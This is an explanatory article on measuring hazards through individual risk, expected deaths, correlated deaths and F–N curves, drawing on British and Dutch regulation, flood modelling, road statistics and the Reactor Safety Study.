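# Individual risk and catastrophe risk in comparisons of hazards

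## Individual risk, expected deaths and societal risk

Hazards differ in how often they kill, how many people they threaten and how many they kill at once. People most often compare them by the chance that a hazard kills a given person within a year. For road traffic in Britain that chance is about 1 in 43,000. Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear power stations and flood defences use this measure to decide how much danger people nearby should have to bear, and some people now use it to discuss the risk that artificial intelligence could kill everyone. It leaves out how many others share the danger and whether they would die separately or together. Safety engineers therefore also use the average number of deaths per year, and the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one kills.

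### Individual risk

Individual risk is the chance per year that a hazard kills a particular person. That person can be real or hypothetical, and the choice of person can greatly change the risk.

The simplest choice is the average member of a population, whose risk is the year's deaths divided by the number of people. This works for roads, which nearly everyone uses, but badly for activities that few people do. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), in which the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's industrial safety regulator, explained its reasoning to the general public, gives hang-gliding as an example. A national average of 1 in 20 million would mean nothing, because hardly anyone hang-glides. Among those who did, about 1 in 670 died each year. The average also depends on who is counted. Michael Barnes, who led the public inquiry into a planned nuclear station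 at Hinkley Point, proposed a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the average risk to a plant's workers. The regulator declined to make this a standard because the result would depend on whether the operator included temporary, contract and non-radiation workers.

A second choice is the person with the most exposure, or someone close to that extreme. The American legal scholar Matthew Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, lists several official tests that differ mainly in whose risk they measure. The Environmental Protection Agency considers tightening its emission standards for a cancer-causing air pollutant if the pollutant adds more than one in a million to the cancer risk of the most exposed individual. The Food and Drug Administration licenses certain food additives based on the risk to a consumer at the 90th percentile of intake. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the average individual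 near a reactor, and its goal for prompt death in an accident works out at 1 in 2 million a year. The first two tests concern risk over a lifetime. A lifetime risk of one in a million, spread evenly over 70 years, is 1 in 70 million a year, so two regulators who both use "one in a million" can differ by a factor of 70 if one means lifetime risk and the other means annual risk.

The third choice is a hypothetical person at a fixed place. The engineer starts with the failure rates of the plant's components and its operators, works out how much gas or radioactivity each failure would release, and then asks how often the wind would carry it to the chosen spot and what it would do to someone there. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, has the calculation in its shortest form:

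individual risk = (yearly probability of an accident) × (probability of death, given the accident)

Suppose a tank ruptures once in 10,000 years, the wind blows towards a certain house one time in ten, and the gas kills half of the unprotected people in its path. The individual risk at the house is then 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/2, or 1 in 200,000 a year. A full assessment calculates this risk for every kind of failure and adds the results.

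Dutch rules assume that the person is always present and has no protection. The resulting measure, location-based risk, describes a place rather than its residents, so planners can map it as contours around a plant and use it before anyone builds a house there. The assumption exaggerates the risk to real residents. The Health and Safety Executive put the accident risk to the worst-placed hypothetical person near a nuclear station at about 1 in a million a year, but noted that the risk to real neighbours is much lower because they go out, travel and can leave in an emergency.

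All these versions count every death equally, whenever it occurs. The regulator estimated that a fatal cancer from radiation typically shortens the victim's life by about 15 years, and a fatal accident by about 35. As one correction, it suggested multiplying the risk of fatal cancer by 15/35, or 0.43. Most published comparisons make no such adjustment.

### Expected deaths and societal risk

Expected deaths are the average number of deaths per year. They equal the frequency of each possible accident times the number of people it would kill, summed over all possible accidents. Multiplying the average individual risk by the size of the population gives the same total.

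The second route shows how much the two measures can differ. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a technical fault that causes a death with probability 1 in 100,000 per car per year. With 1,000 such cars on Dutch roads, the fault kills an average of 0.01 people a year, or one per century. With 10 million cars, it kills an average of 100 people a year. Each owner faces the same risk in both cases, but the public may well find the second intolerable.

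Expected deaths also don't distinguish frequent small accidents from rare large ones. The Dutch textbook gives an example with two installations. One has an accident every 100 years on average, and each accident kills one person. The other has an accident every 10,000 years on average, and each kills 100. Both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year. Societal risk, the third measure, distinguishes them by keeping the frequency of accidents separate from their size.

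Societal risk, which the Dutch call group risk, is the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one kills. Describing it always takes a pair of numbers. For example, the Health and Safety Executive estimated that Britain had about one fire a year that killed ten or more people, and a chance of about 1 in 1,000 a year of an aircraft accident that killed 500. A series of such pairs makes up an F–N curve, the standard graph in this field. British officials also used "societal risk" more broadly to include economic loss and political disruption, but most later work on limits has considered only deaths.

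### What the road figures measure

Road traffic is the usual example of individual risk, partly because the data are good. In Great Britain, 1,602 people died on the roads in 2024, or 24 per million inhabitants, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025). The transport research company TRL (2026), citing the department's release, gave the final count for 2025 as 1,538. That is about 23 deaths per million people, the 1 in 43,000 given above. Highways Magazine described the 2025 count as the lowest on record outside the pandemic years.

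American roads are far more dangerous. Crashes killed 39,254 people in 2024, or 11.54 per 100,000 (about 1 in 8,700), according to *Quick Facts 2024* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For 2025 there is so far only a projection of 36,640 deaths, from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). In a population of about 340 million, that would be a risk of roughly 1 in 9,300.

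Few other causes of accidental death are recorded as completely as road crashes. Since 1975, the American figures have included every crash on a public road that kills someone within 30 days. In Britain, the Department for Transport compared police reports with death registrations and found that the police miss very few road deaths, if any. Revisions are also small. *Reported road casualties Great Britain provisional results 2025* gave a count of 1,556 deaths, about 1% above the final count.

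The totals are also steady because they consist of many small, nearly independent events, whose random variations mostly cancel out. The 39,254 American road deaths of 2024 happened in 36,297 separate crashes, an average of 1.08 deaths per crash. Chance alone would typically shift a total of 39,000 by about its square root, some 200 deaths, or 0.5%. Actual changes are larger because driving conditions and behaviour change. Between 2014 and 2025 the American total ranged from 32,744 to 43,230, and its largest yearly change was a rise of 10.8% in 2021, during the pandemic. Even so, last year's total is a reasonable forecast of this year's.

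The average still combines people with very different risks. Men made up 76% of those who died on British roads in 2024. Per mile travelled, motorcyclists died at more than 40 times the rate of people in cars.

### Traffic as a yardstick

A familiar risk that most people accept and statisticians can measure well is an obvious standard for judging others. The best-known British example, a comparison with traffic deaths, arose almost incidentally. In its 1992 paper, the Health and Safety Executive first looked for the highest risk that any substantial group of workers ordinarily accepted, and settled on about 1 in 1,000 a year. It reasoned that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter, because members of the public have less choice than workers and include people who are especially vulnerable. This made 1 in 10,000 a year the highest risk that any large industrial plant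 should impose on any member of the public. The Executive added that this level "as it happens" equalled the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident.

So the traffic figure served as a check on a limit that the regulator had set on other grounds. The check was fair at the time, when traffic killed over 5,000 people a year in a country of some 55 million, or about 1 in 11,000. British roads have since become so much safer that the 1992 limit is now more than four times the average risk of a road death. The regulator also proposed 1 in a million a year as a "broadly acceptable" risk, below which it would not ask for further spending. It said this was about a hundred times lower than the risk from traffic, but it is now about 23 times lower.

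Dutch engineers built traffic into the formula itself. An official advisory committee on flood defences took as its baseline the yearly risk of death in traffic for young men, the group most likely to die that way, and put it at 1 in 10,000. It then proposed that individual risk should stay below

β × 1/10,000 per year

where β is a policy factor that depends on how voluntary the activity is and how much the person gains from it. In the version TU Delft gives, β is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for living behind a dike and 0.01 for living near a factory. The last value yields a limit of 1 in a million a year.

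The British and Dutch baselines agree only because they refer to different groups of people. The British comparison used the average inhabitant, whereas the Dutch committee chose young men, which gave a risk of 1 in 10,000. The average Dutch risk in traffic is about 1 in 25,000. Such baselines vary with the group, the decade and the country. In the Department for Transport's international comparison for 2024, road deaths ranged from 16 per million people in Norway to 78 in Serbia. The average risk in the United States today is still slightly higher than 1 in 10,000.

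The reasoning behind the Dutch formula also has a weakness, because it assumes that accident statistics show what society has decided to accept. People may put up with road deaths because they need to travel, without having accepted the number in any stronger sense. The Health and Safety Executive warned that the same chance of death from two hazards need not mean the same to everyone, since people differ in how much they dread each hazard and how much choice they have. The traffic comparison works well for conveying the size of an unfamiliar risk to one person, but it is much weaker as proof that the person ought to accept it.

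### Small risks to very many people

An annual risk of death of one in a million is reassuringly low for the neighbours of a single plant. If 10,000 people live there and all bear that risk, the plant kills one of them per century on average. If the world's 8 billion people all bore the same risk, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year, about five times the number on Britain's roads.

Tests based only on individual risk do not reflect this difference. Adler treats them as the leading example of "de minimis" criteria, under which a decision depends at least partly on whether the probability of some outcome is below a low threshold. In the tests he lists, the regulator assesses the risk to one person, identified by exposure, regardless of how many people are exposed. Two food additives that each give every consumer a lifetime cancer risk of exactly one in a million therefore get the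 same result. If 10,000 people eat the first and 300 million eat the second, the expected numbers of cancers are 0.01 and 300.

Adler's own objection is more general. He considers a range of moral theories, some concerned only with consequences and some not, and concludes that a fully rational official who wanted to do right would have little reason to use such thresholds under any of them. One practical defence is that thresholds save the cost of analysing every small risk. Adler grants that this may justify some thresholds, but finds that nobody has worked out how to tell which ones. A second practical defence is that thresholds might constrain unreliable officials, because a clear cutoff is easier to enforce than a vague standard. Adler doubts this, since the claim that a risk falls below one in a million usually rests on an assessment that experts can dispute.

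The first defence is the better one, and it may be enough for a hazard that affects few people. But it does little to justify leaving out the size of the population. If the regulator already knows roughly how many people are exposed, multiplying that number by the individual risk shows whether the total risk is small too.

When advising on building near chemical works, Britain's Health and Safety Executive opposed new homes where a person's yearly chance of receiving a dangerous dose exceeded 1 in 100,000. For a large development such as a housing estate, it lowered the threshold to 1 in a million. This was a rough way to account for the number of residents, used because a proper calculation of societal risk was often too difficult.

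In an appendix to the 1992 paper, the regulator stated that the risk to an individual is "not an adequate measure of the total risks" from a plant, because the number of people at risk matters too. It also pointed to how unevenly harm can fall. Those affected may live far apart, and some may not yet be born. Releases vary enormously in size, and a given release may reach many people or only a few, each at a different level of risk. A major accident also does damage that no individual's chance of death reflects. Chernobyl, for example, caused local disruption, lost electricity production and fear well beyond the Soviet Union. Ideally, the regulator wanted a table of all the possible outcomes, each with its own probability. It was willing to add a single weighted total to the table, but preferred not to use the total instead. Such a table would list a frequent small accident and a rare large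 one separately, even if they contributed the same number of expected deaths.

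## How correlation turns the same individual risk into a catastrophe

Two hazards can give every person the same yearly chance of death and cause the same expected number of deaths, yet one may kill people one at a time and the other all at once. They differ in correlation, the degree to which people's deaths tend to fall in the same years. Deaths are independent if one person's death doesn't affect the chance of anyone else's, and perfectly correlated if either everyone dies or nobody does. Most hazards lie in between, and in a large population even a slight correlation matters to the risk of catastrophe.

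### The same risk with and without correlation

Road traffic killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). In a population of roughly 8 billion, that is an individual risk of about 1 in 6,900 a year.

If these deaths were fully independent and the risk stayed the same from year to year, the toll would hardly vary. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the average, would be about 1,100 deaths, or 0.1% of the total. In roughly two years out of three, the toll would be within that many deaths of the average. A year with 10,000 deaths above the average would be more than nine standard deviations out and would practically never happen.

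A different hazard could give each person the same 1.45 in 10,000 chance of dying each year but kill either everyone or no one. The chance that all 8 billion people die would then be 1.45 in 10,000 each year, or about 1.4% over a century. Expected deaths would be 8 billion × 1.45/10,000, or 1.16 million a year, the same as on the roads.

No actual year would have a toll near that average. Statisticians know the pattern from milder cases. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (Elmore, 2020) discusses studies of birth defects in laboratory animals, where littermates share genes and surroundings. A common model for such data can put all the probability on two outcomes, no defects or a defect in every littermate, making a result near the average very unlikely.

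Someone who cared only about their own chance of death would have no reason to prefer one hazard to the other, but the risk from the all-or-nothing hazard is much harder to estimate. One year of road deaths is enough to estimate the road risk closely. For the all-or-nothing hazard, there is a 98.6% chance that a century of records would contain no deaths, and those records would look the same if the hazard did not exist. Any estimate would have to come from understanding how the event could happen.

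### How much correlation it takes

One formula covers both extremes and everything between them:

Var = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Var is the variance of the yearly number of deaths, which is the square of the standard deviation. n is the number of people, and p is the individual risk. ρ (rho) is the correlation between the deaths of two people, averaged over all pairs. It is 0 if deaths are independent and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. The first part, np(1 − p), is the variance for independent deaths, and the square bracket is the factor by which correlation multiplies it.

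The formula follows from the general rule that the variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every pair, counted in both orders. Each of the n people contributes p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds ρp(1 − p). *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) proves this in a few lines and also shows that ρ cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), because a variance cannot be negative. For 8 billion people that limit is practically zero, so the average correlation can be strongly positive but never noticeably negative.

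Small correlations matter because there are so many pairs of people, about 32 billion billion in a population of eight billion. If ρ is one in a million, the bracket is about 8,001, and the standard deviation is multiplied by its square root, about 90. This raises the typical variation in the toll from 1,100 deaths to 96,000. With perfect correlation, it would be 96 million.

Nobody could detect a correlation of one in a million by looking at two people. If two events each have probability p and their correlation is ρ, the chance that both happen is p² + ρp(1 − p), a formula that *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) uses for loan defaults. That correlation would raise the chance that two given people both die on the roads in the same year from 2.10 to 2.12 in 100 million.

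We can also divide the number of people by the bracket to get the equivalent number of independent people. John, Bang and colleagues (2026) make a similar adjustment in medicine in *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials*, where they pool trials in which a single patient compares two treatments several times. Because one patient's results tend to resemble each other, they divide the weight of those results by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the patient's number of comparisons. With a correlation of one in a million, the same division turns 8 billion people into the equivalent of about 1 million independent ones.

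The formula gives only the spread of the yearly toll, and very different hazards can have the same n, p and ρ. Each hazard in the table below has an expected toll of 1.16 million deaths a year, a correlation of one in a million and a standard deviation of about 96,000 deaths.

| How the deaths are linked | What happens |
|---|---|
| People belong to separate groups of 8,000, and each group lives or dies together | About 145 disasters a year, each with 8,000 deaths |
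| Everyone's risk rises and falls together, typically by 8% | Separate deaths, with a toll of 1.06 to 1.26 million in two years out of three |
| Deaths are independent, except for a tiny chance that everyone dies at once | About 1.16 million separate deaths in almost every year, and a 1 in 6.9 billion chance per year of total loss |

Only the last of these hazards can realistically kill everyone, but neither the average nor the standard deviation shows this. A single correlation figure therefore cannot replace a full description of societal risk.

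Real traffic is closest to the middle row. iRAP's *WHO new data*, a summary by a road-safety charity, reports that the number of road deaths worldwide fell by 9% between 2011 and 2025. The drop of about 115,000 deaths is more than 100 times the standard deviation for independent deaths. Much of it is a gradual trend, which a forecaster can allow for, but it shows that laws, vehicles and travel habits change the risk for many people together. The count is also less exact than the independent model would suggest. In May 2026, WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) still gave a yearly toll of about 1.19 million, 30,000 more than the July figure. Road traffic is still not a catastrophic hazard, because even a bad year consists of a great many small crashes.

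### Polders that flood together

Much of the Netherlands is low-lying land that dikes keep dry. For planning, Dutch engineers divide the country into "dike rings", areas enclosed by dikes or high ground. Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant, in *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, consider two such areas, each with a yearly flood probability P and N deaths if it floods. If the two never flood together, a flood with N deaths has a yearly probability of 2P, and a flood with 2N deaths cannot happen. If they always flood together, the probability of a flood is only P, but it kills 2N people. Expected deaths per year are 2PN in both cases, and each resident's individual risk is the same.

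Two real areas in the data fit the example. The Hoeksche Waard and the Alblasserwaard with its neighbour Vijfheerenlanden each had an estimated flood probability of 1 in 2,000 a year and an estimated average of 332 deaths per flood. If the two areas never flooded together, a flood would kill 332 people every 1,000 years on average. If they always flooded together, a flood would kill 664 people every 2,000 years on average. Independent floods would be very close to the first case, since both areas would flood in the same year only about once in 4 million years.

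Joint flooding has happened before. In the great flood of 1953, the dikes broke in about 140 places, spread over roughly ten of today's dike rings. The water covered about 5% of the country (Kolen and Nicolai, 2025, *BREACH-METHOD*).

Jonkman and colleagues estimated how this possibility changes the national flood risk. They first assumed that no two dike rings flood in the same event, and added up the probabilities of floods of each size. Then they sorted the dike rings into five water systems, such as the coast and the upper rivers, and assumed that all the rings in a system flood at once, so they added up the deaths instead. The second calculation gave markedly higher death tolls for the rare, large floods. Most of the risk of floods with more than 500 deaths came from the tidal stretches of the rivers, where both the sea and the rivers threaten the land. The researchers lacked a model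 of how one breach affects the next, and described their assumption as somewhat conservative.

De Bruijn, Diermanse and Beckers (2014) built such a model for the delta of the Rhine and Meuse in *An advanced method for flood risk analysis in river deltas*. They simulated 2,000 combinations of sea level, river flow, dike strength and evacuation. When a dike broke in the simulation, water left the river and the level downstream fell, which made further breaches less likely. Including this effect reduced the number of breaches by 70 to 80%. It cut the yearly chance of a flood with more than 10,000 deaths by a factor of about 300, from about 9 in 100,000 to 3 in 10 million. The yearly chance of any fatal flood stayed close to 1.4%.

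Expected deaths also fell, from 8.4 to 3.3 a year, so this does not test correlation alone. But that is a reduction by a factor of only 2.5, compared with 300 for the largest floods. The result also means that assuming complete correlation can badly exaggerate the danger.

Assuming independence can exaggerate the chance that any flood happens at all. Dikes that fail independently can cause floods in several different years, while dikes that all fail in the same storm cause a flood in only one. Kolen and Nicolai examined the standard Dutch method, which treats all 234 sections of the main flood defences as independent. It gives a 1 in 3 chance each year of a flood somewhere in the country. Assuming full correlation along the coast and within the upper river systems lowers that chance to 1 in 20.

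The main defences have not failed on a large scale since 1953. If the yearly chance of a flood were a constant 1 in 3, the chance of 72 years without one would be less than one in a trillion. At 1 in 20, it would be about 1 in 40. Kolen and Nicolai consider even 1 in 20 implausible and put the yearly chance at between 1 in 57 and 1 in 91. Part of that reduction comes from emergency repairs and from dikes that are damaged but hold. It relies on the judgement of a panel of experts, and there have been too few floods to check it against.

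### Why deaths coincide

In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several components that might otherwise have failed separately. Deaths can likewise share a cause, often a single physical event that reaches many people, such as a storm surge. The Health and Safety Executive put the risk of death by lightning in Britain at 1 in 10 million a year, and observed that people treat it as negligible partly because lightning generally kills one person at a time. A dam can impose an equally small individual risk on people in the valley below it, but they would die together. When water overtopped a dam in northern Italy in 1963, it killed more than 2,000 people.

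The shared exposure can also be long-lasting and less visible. Elmore analyses a survey of 2,946 children from 1,051 families in a poor region of north-eastern Brazil. Child deaths clustered within families more than they would have if they were independent. Children in one family share much of their environment, so a danger to one is often a danger to the others.

Machines that are far apart can fail together if they share a design. If every car of one model has the same faulty part, the same cold spell may break many of them. This matters most for safety equipment, because engineers install backups on the assumption that the main device and the backup will rarely fail together. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in a million. With a correlation of only 0.05, perhaps because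 the pumps have the same flawed valve, both fail about one time in 20,000, or some fifty times as often. A third identical pump may add little protection, so a pump of a different make could help much more.

Equipment of different designs can still fail together if it depends on the same support, as when two dissimilar pumps lose their shared power supply. In the Rhine–Meuse delta, many dikes in the tidal area depend on a movable storm surge barrier. De Bruijn and colleagues found that this area accounted for only 0.4 of the delta's 3.3 expected deaths a year, but for most of the risk of floods with more than about 8,000 deaths. A single surge can breach many dikes there, especially if the barrier fails to close. The residents also depend on the same forecasts and roads. Storm surges give less than a day's warning, so on average only 15% of people in the tidal area would get out in time,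 compared with 75% along the upper rivers.

Contagion needs no common cause, because one failure or infection leads to another. If each death from a disease leads to an average of 0.9 further deaths, a chain that starts with one death will average ten in total. At 0.99, the average is a hundred. Above 1, the chain can keep growing until people change their behaviour or too few people are left to infect. Chains averaging ten deaths produce the same expected deaths as single deaths if they start a tenth as often. Dike failures can spread similarly if water from one breach puts pressure on the next line of defence, although a breach can also relieve the dikes downstream. Unlike a dam failure, contagion takes time to spread, so people may be able to stop it after the first deaths.

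## How an F–N curve is built, read and compared with a limit

An F–N curve is a graph of societal risk. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. One curve can cover accidents ranging from a fire that kills two workers to a gas release that kills a thousand residents.

### Building a curve from three accidents

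Suppose that only three accidents can happen at a chemical site. A fire that kills 2 people has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, an explosion that kills 30 has a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and a gas release that kills 1,000 has a frequency of 1 in a million. To find F for any N, we add the frequencies of all the accidents that kill at least N people:

| N | Accidents that kill at least N | F per year |
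|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Fire, explosion, gas release | 0.001101 |
| 3 to 30 | Explosion, gas release | 0.000101 |
| 31 to 1,000 | Gas release | 0.000001 |
| Over 1,000 | None | 0 |

On the graph, these values form a staircase that descends from left to right. It can never rise, because every accident that kills at least 31 people also kills at least 30.

Adding up F for every value of N gives the expected deaths:

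2 × 0.001101 + 28 × 0.000101 + 970 × 0.000001 = 0.006 per year

Each multiplier is the number of values of N on that step. Multiplying each accident's frequency by its number of deaths gives 0.002 + 0.003 + 0.001, the same total. The two methods agree because both count an accident's frequency once for each death. The explosion, with 30 deaths, adds its frequency to every value from F(1) to F(30). The sum is also the area under the staircase. Engineers can treat other losses the same way. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, another chapter of the Dutch textbook, describes curves of financial damage, or FD curves.

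Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, on which every tenfold increase takes up the same distance. On ordinary scales the site's curve would be unreadable, because the steps at 2 and 30 deaths would fall within the first 3% of the width and the last step would be about a thousandth as high as the first. But areas on a logarithmic graph no longer correspond to expected deaths. The stretch from 30 to 1,000 deaths fills half the width of the site's graph but contributes only 16% of the expected deaths.

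### Reading the curve

F(N) is the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, but people often take it for the chance of exactly N deaths. At the invented site, F(20) is 0.000101, though no accident there can kill exactly 20 people. The frequency of exactly 30 deaths is the height of the drop after 30, F(30) − F(31), or 0.0001. In *Risk Criteria* (2007), the risk consultant Steve Lewis lists the cumulative form as a drawback of these graphs because non-specialists find it hard to interpret. London Reconnections' introduction to the subject, *Transport vs other catastrophic risks*, explains the axes correctly but then wrongly puts the accidents with the most deaths on the left.

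Specialists sometimes confuse two curves that can look alike, a mistake Beninson and Lindell warned against in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*. A criterion curve sets the highest acceptable probability for a single accident of each size, whereas a density curve gives the estimated probability per unit of consequence. A density curve also differs from an F–N curve. If F falls in proportion to 1/N, the density falls in proportion to 1/N², so an engineer who compared a density curve with a limit meant for F would be using the wrong slope.

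An F–N curve does not show who would die. Suppose the fire always kills the same two night-shift operators. Each then has an individual risk of 1 in 1,000 a year from the fire, about the highest risk that Britain's regulator thought any group of workers ordinarily accepted. If the fire is equally likely to kill any two of 2,000 employees, each has a risk of 1 in a million a year. The F–N curve is the same in both cases, so regulators who use it still need a separate limit on individual risk.

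The curve also doesn't show that some parts of it are less certain than others. The right-hand end often describes accidents that nobody has ever seen, so their frequencies are poorly known. If the gas release were really ten times as frequent as the analyst believed, F(1) would rise by less than 1%, but F(1,000) would rise tenfold, and expected deaths would go from 0.006 to 0.015 a year.

### Limit lines and their slope

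A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and ask that a site's curve stay below it. The usual formula is

F = C/N^α

C is the highest frequency that the line allows for accidents with at least one death, and α is the slope. Taking logarithms gives log F = log C − α log N, so the limit is a straight line on logarithmic scales. At a slope of 1, accidents with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, and at a slope of 2 they must be a hundred times rarer. Arguments for a slope above 1 are in the section "Should one accident with a thousand deaths count for more than a thousand with one?".

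With C set at 0.01 for illustration, the invented site compares with the two limits as follows:

| N | The site's F | Limit at slope 1 | Limit at slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001101 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 30 | 0.000101 | 0.00033 | 0.000011 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 |

It is enough to check these three points because the curve is flat between them while the limit falls, so the curve is highest relative to the limit at the right-hand end of each step. The site meets the limit with slope 1 everywhere, but it exceeds the limit with slope 2 by a factor of about 9 at 30 deaths and by a factor of 100 at 1,000 deaths.

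The choice of C and α depends on what the line covers. Lewis imagines a company that could survive an accident with ten or more deaths once in 10 years, and an accident with a hundred or more once in 300 years. An accident with ten times the deaths must then be 30 times rarer, which makes the slope about 1.5. If the company runs 30 plants and shares the allowance equally, each plant's line has the same slope but a C 30 times lower.

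Another way to choose a limit is to look at existing risks. TU Delft describes a project to store petrochemicals in large tanks on soft ground in Tokyo Bay, where an earthquake could rupture them. The engineers persuaded the regulator by plotting the tanks' risk beside that of other engineering works around the world. Like the Dutch baseline from traffic deaths, this method assumes that society has accepted the risks it already lives with. The limits chosen by national regulators are described under "British limits for accidents with many deaths" and "Dutch limits for accidents with many deaths".

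The slope also determines whether the line limits expected deaths. Imagine a hazard whose curve runs exactly along a limit line with C = 0.01, up to some largest possible accident, and then drops to zero. Summing F gives its expected deaths per year:

| Deaths in the largest accident | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.0155 |
| 1,000 | 0.075 | 0.0164 |
| 1 million | 0.144 | 0.0164 |
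| 8 billion | 0.234 | 0.0164 |

At slope 1 the sum is C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which has no upper bound. Each tenfold increase in the size of the largest accident adds about 2.3 × C, however rare such accidents are. At slope 2 the sum is C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), which approaches C × π²/6, or about 1.64 × C, and large accidents add almost nothing to it. The sum converges for any slope above 1, but more slowly when the slope is close to 1.

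In practice the sum always ends at some largest possible accident. Beninson and Lindell point out that a reactor cannot release more iodine than the site holds. At slope 1 the expected deaths also grow slowly, only tripling when the largest accident counted goes from a thousand deaths to the whole of humanity. Still, an analyst who leaves out the largest accidents at that slope leaves out a real part of the total.

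### From Farmer's line to the Reactor Safety Study

Limit lines began with the siting of nuclear reactors. In 1967 the British safety specialist F. R. Farmer proposed that engineers estimate the probabilities of reactor accidents, and that a reactor should cause fewer than 0.01 premature deaths a year. *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (Griesmeyer and Okrent, 1981) describes the line that went with this proposal. The horizontal axis showed the amount of radioactive iodine-131 an accident would release, rather than the number of deaths. The line had a slope of 1.5, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times rarer. Later British papers changed the slope to 1.

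Farmer's line applied to one accident sequence at a time, whereas an F–N curve adds the frequencies of accidents together. Okrent's letter *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation* (1975) pointed out that if many sequences lie just below the line, each one passes, but the total risk can be far higher than the line suggests. For example, the limit with slope 1 above allows accidents with 30 or more deaths a frequency of 0.00033 a year. If a plant had a hundred possible accident sequences that would each kill 30 people, each with a frequency of 0.0001 a year, every sequence would pass on its own, but their combined frequency would be 0.01 a year, or thirty times the limit. Farmer had expected only a few sequences to lie near the line, which would make the problem small. A cumulative curve avoids the problem without that assumption, provided that the analyst has found all the sequences.

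The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, presented full F–N curves for deaths. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the three-year project. His team had to calculate the risk because no American commercial reactor had yet had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity. They used event trees, which start from a failure such as a burst cooling pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. Fault trees traced the failure of each system back to its parts. Further models estimated where the radioactivity would go and whom it would harm.

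The study's Executive Summary compared reactors with other hazards in two ways. The first was individual risk. It estimated that a person living in the general vicinity of a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance a year of being killed by a reactor accident. A table compared this with the average American's risk from motor vehicles (1 in 4,000, more than a million times higher), air travel (1 in 100,000) and lightning (1 in 2 million).

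For large accidents, the summary used F–N curves. One graph compared 100 reactors with fires, explosions, chemical releases, dam failures and air crashes, and another compared them with natural disasters and meteorites. According to the summary, non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than the reactors to kill large numbers of people. Cars, by far the largest cause of death in the table, did not appear on these graphs because, according to a note, data were lacking. Their absence makes little difference to the comparison of large accidents, because a car crash seldom kills more than a few people.

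The graphs counted only deaths soon after an accident. According to the study, other hazards lacked figures for long-term effects, so including them for reactors alone would have made the comparison inconsistent. But delayed cancers are a major part of what people fear from a reactor accident. The summary discussed them separately and said that even a large accident would cause increases that were difficult to detect. An increase that is difficult to detect can still mean many deaths. If 2 million people in a region were going to die of cancer anyway, 1,000 further deaths would raise the total by only 0.05%.

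G. H. Kinchin of the UK Atomic Energy Authority later dealt with this by proposing separate limits. Griesmeyer and Okrent report that Kinchin wanted the combined risk of early deaths from 100 British reactors to be roughly comparable with the risk from meteorites. The limit for delayed deaths was thirty times more lenient.

Congressman Udall, who chaired a House committee, soon wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with misgivings about WASH-1400, particularly its Executive Summary, and the agency appointed a review group under Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group called the method sound and wanted the agency to use it more. They could not tell whether the estimated accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty.

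Some of the errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The study left out the ability of operators to improvise during an accident, and it often used cautious values for uncertain quantities. Other errors made reactors look safer than they were. The study dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, and the reviewers did not believe it had shown that fires, earthquakes and human error were negligible as starting points for accidents. They also found that some of the statistical methods were wrong and that the calculations were so hard to follow that proper review was difficult.

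Harold Lewis's group was especially critical of the Executive Summary, the part that most politicians and members of the public had read. They thought it did not adequately show the full consequences of an accident or stress how uncertain the probabilities were. Notes on its graphs gave the uncertainty for reactors as a factor of 5 either way in probability and a factor of 4 in the number of deaths. Those factors are much smaller than the gap of 10,000. Even a hundredfold error in probability would have left reactors well below the other hazards, so the ranking for early deaths may have been right. But the reviewers could not say how large the errors were, so the figure of 10,000 deserved little confidence.

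Beninson and Lindell raised a different objection, to comparing calculated averages for very rare accidents with recorded death rates. They cited a German study of 25 reactors, in which the standard deviation of the yearly radiation dose to the population was about 45,000 times the average, and concluded that the average was not a meaningful basis for comparison. This goes too far, since a wide spread of outcomes does not make an average wrong, and a decision-maker may still want to know it. But their argument does show why nobody should read the 1 in 5 billion like the 1 in 4,000 for cars, which describes what happens nearly every year.

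### Curves from records and curves from models

When a hazard has killed people often enough, the curve can come from accident records. The statistician Andrew Evans drew such curves for British rail, road and air accidents in the Health and Safety Executive's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, which covered 1967 to 2001. For railways, Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, lists 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns between 1967 and 2019, with 321 deaths. Dividing the number of accidents of at least each size by the 53 years gives the points of an F–N curve:

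| N | Accidents with N or more deaths | F per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 44 | 0.83 |
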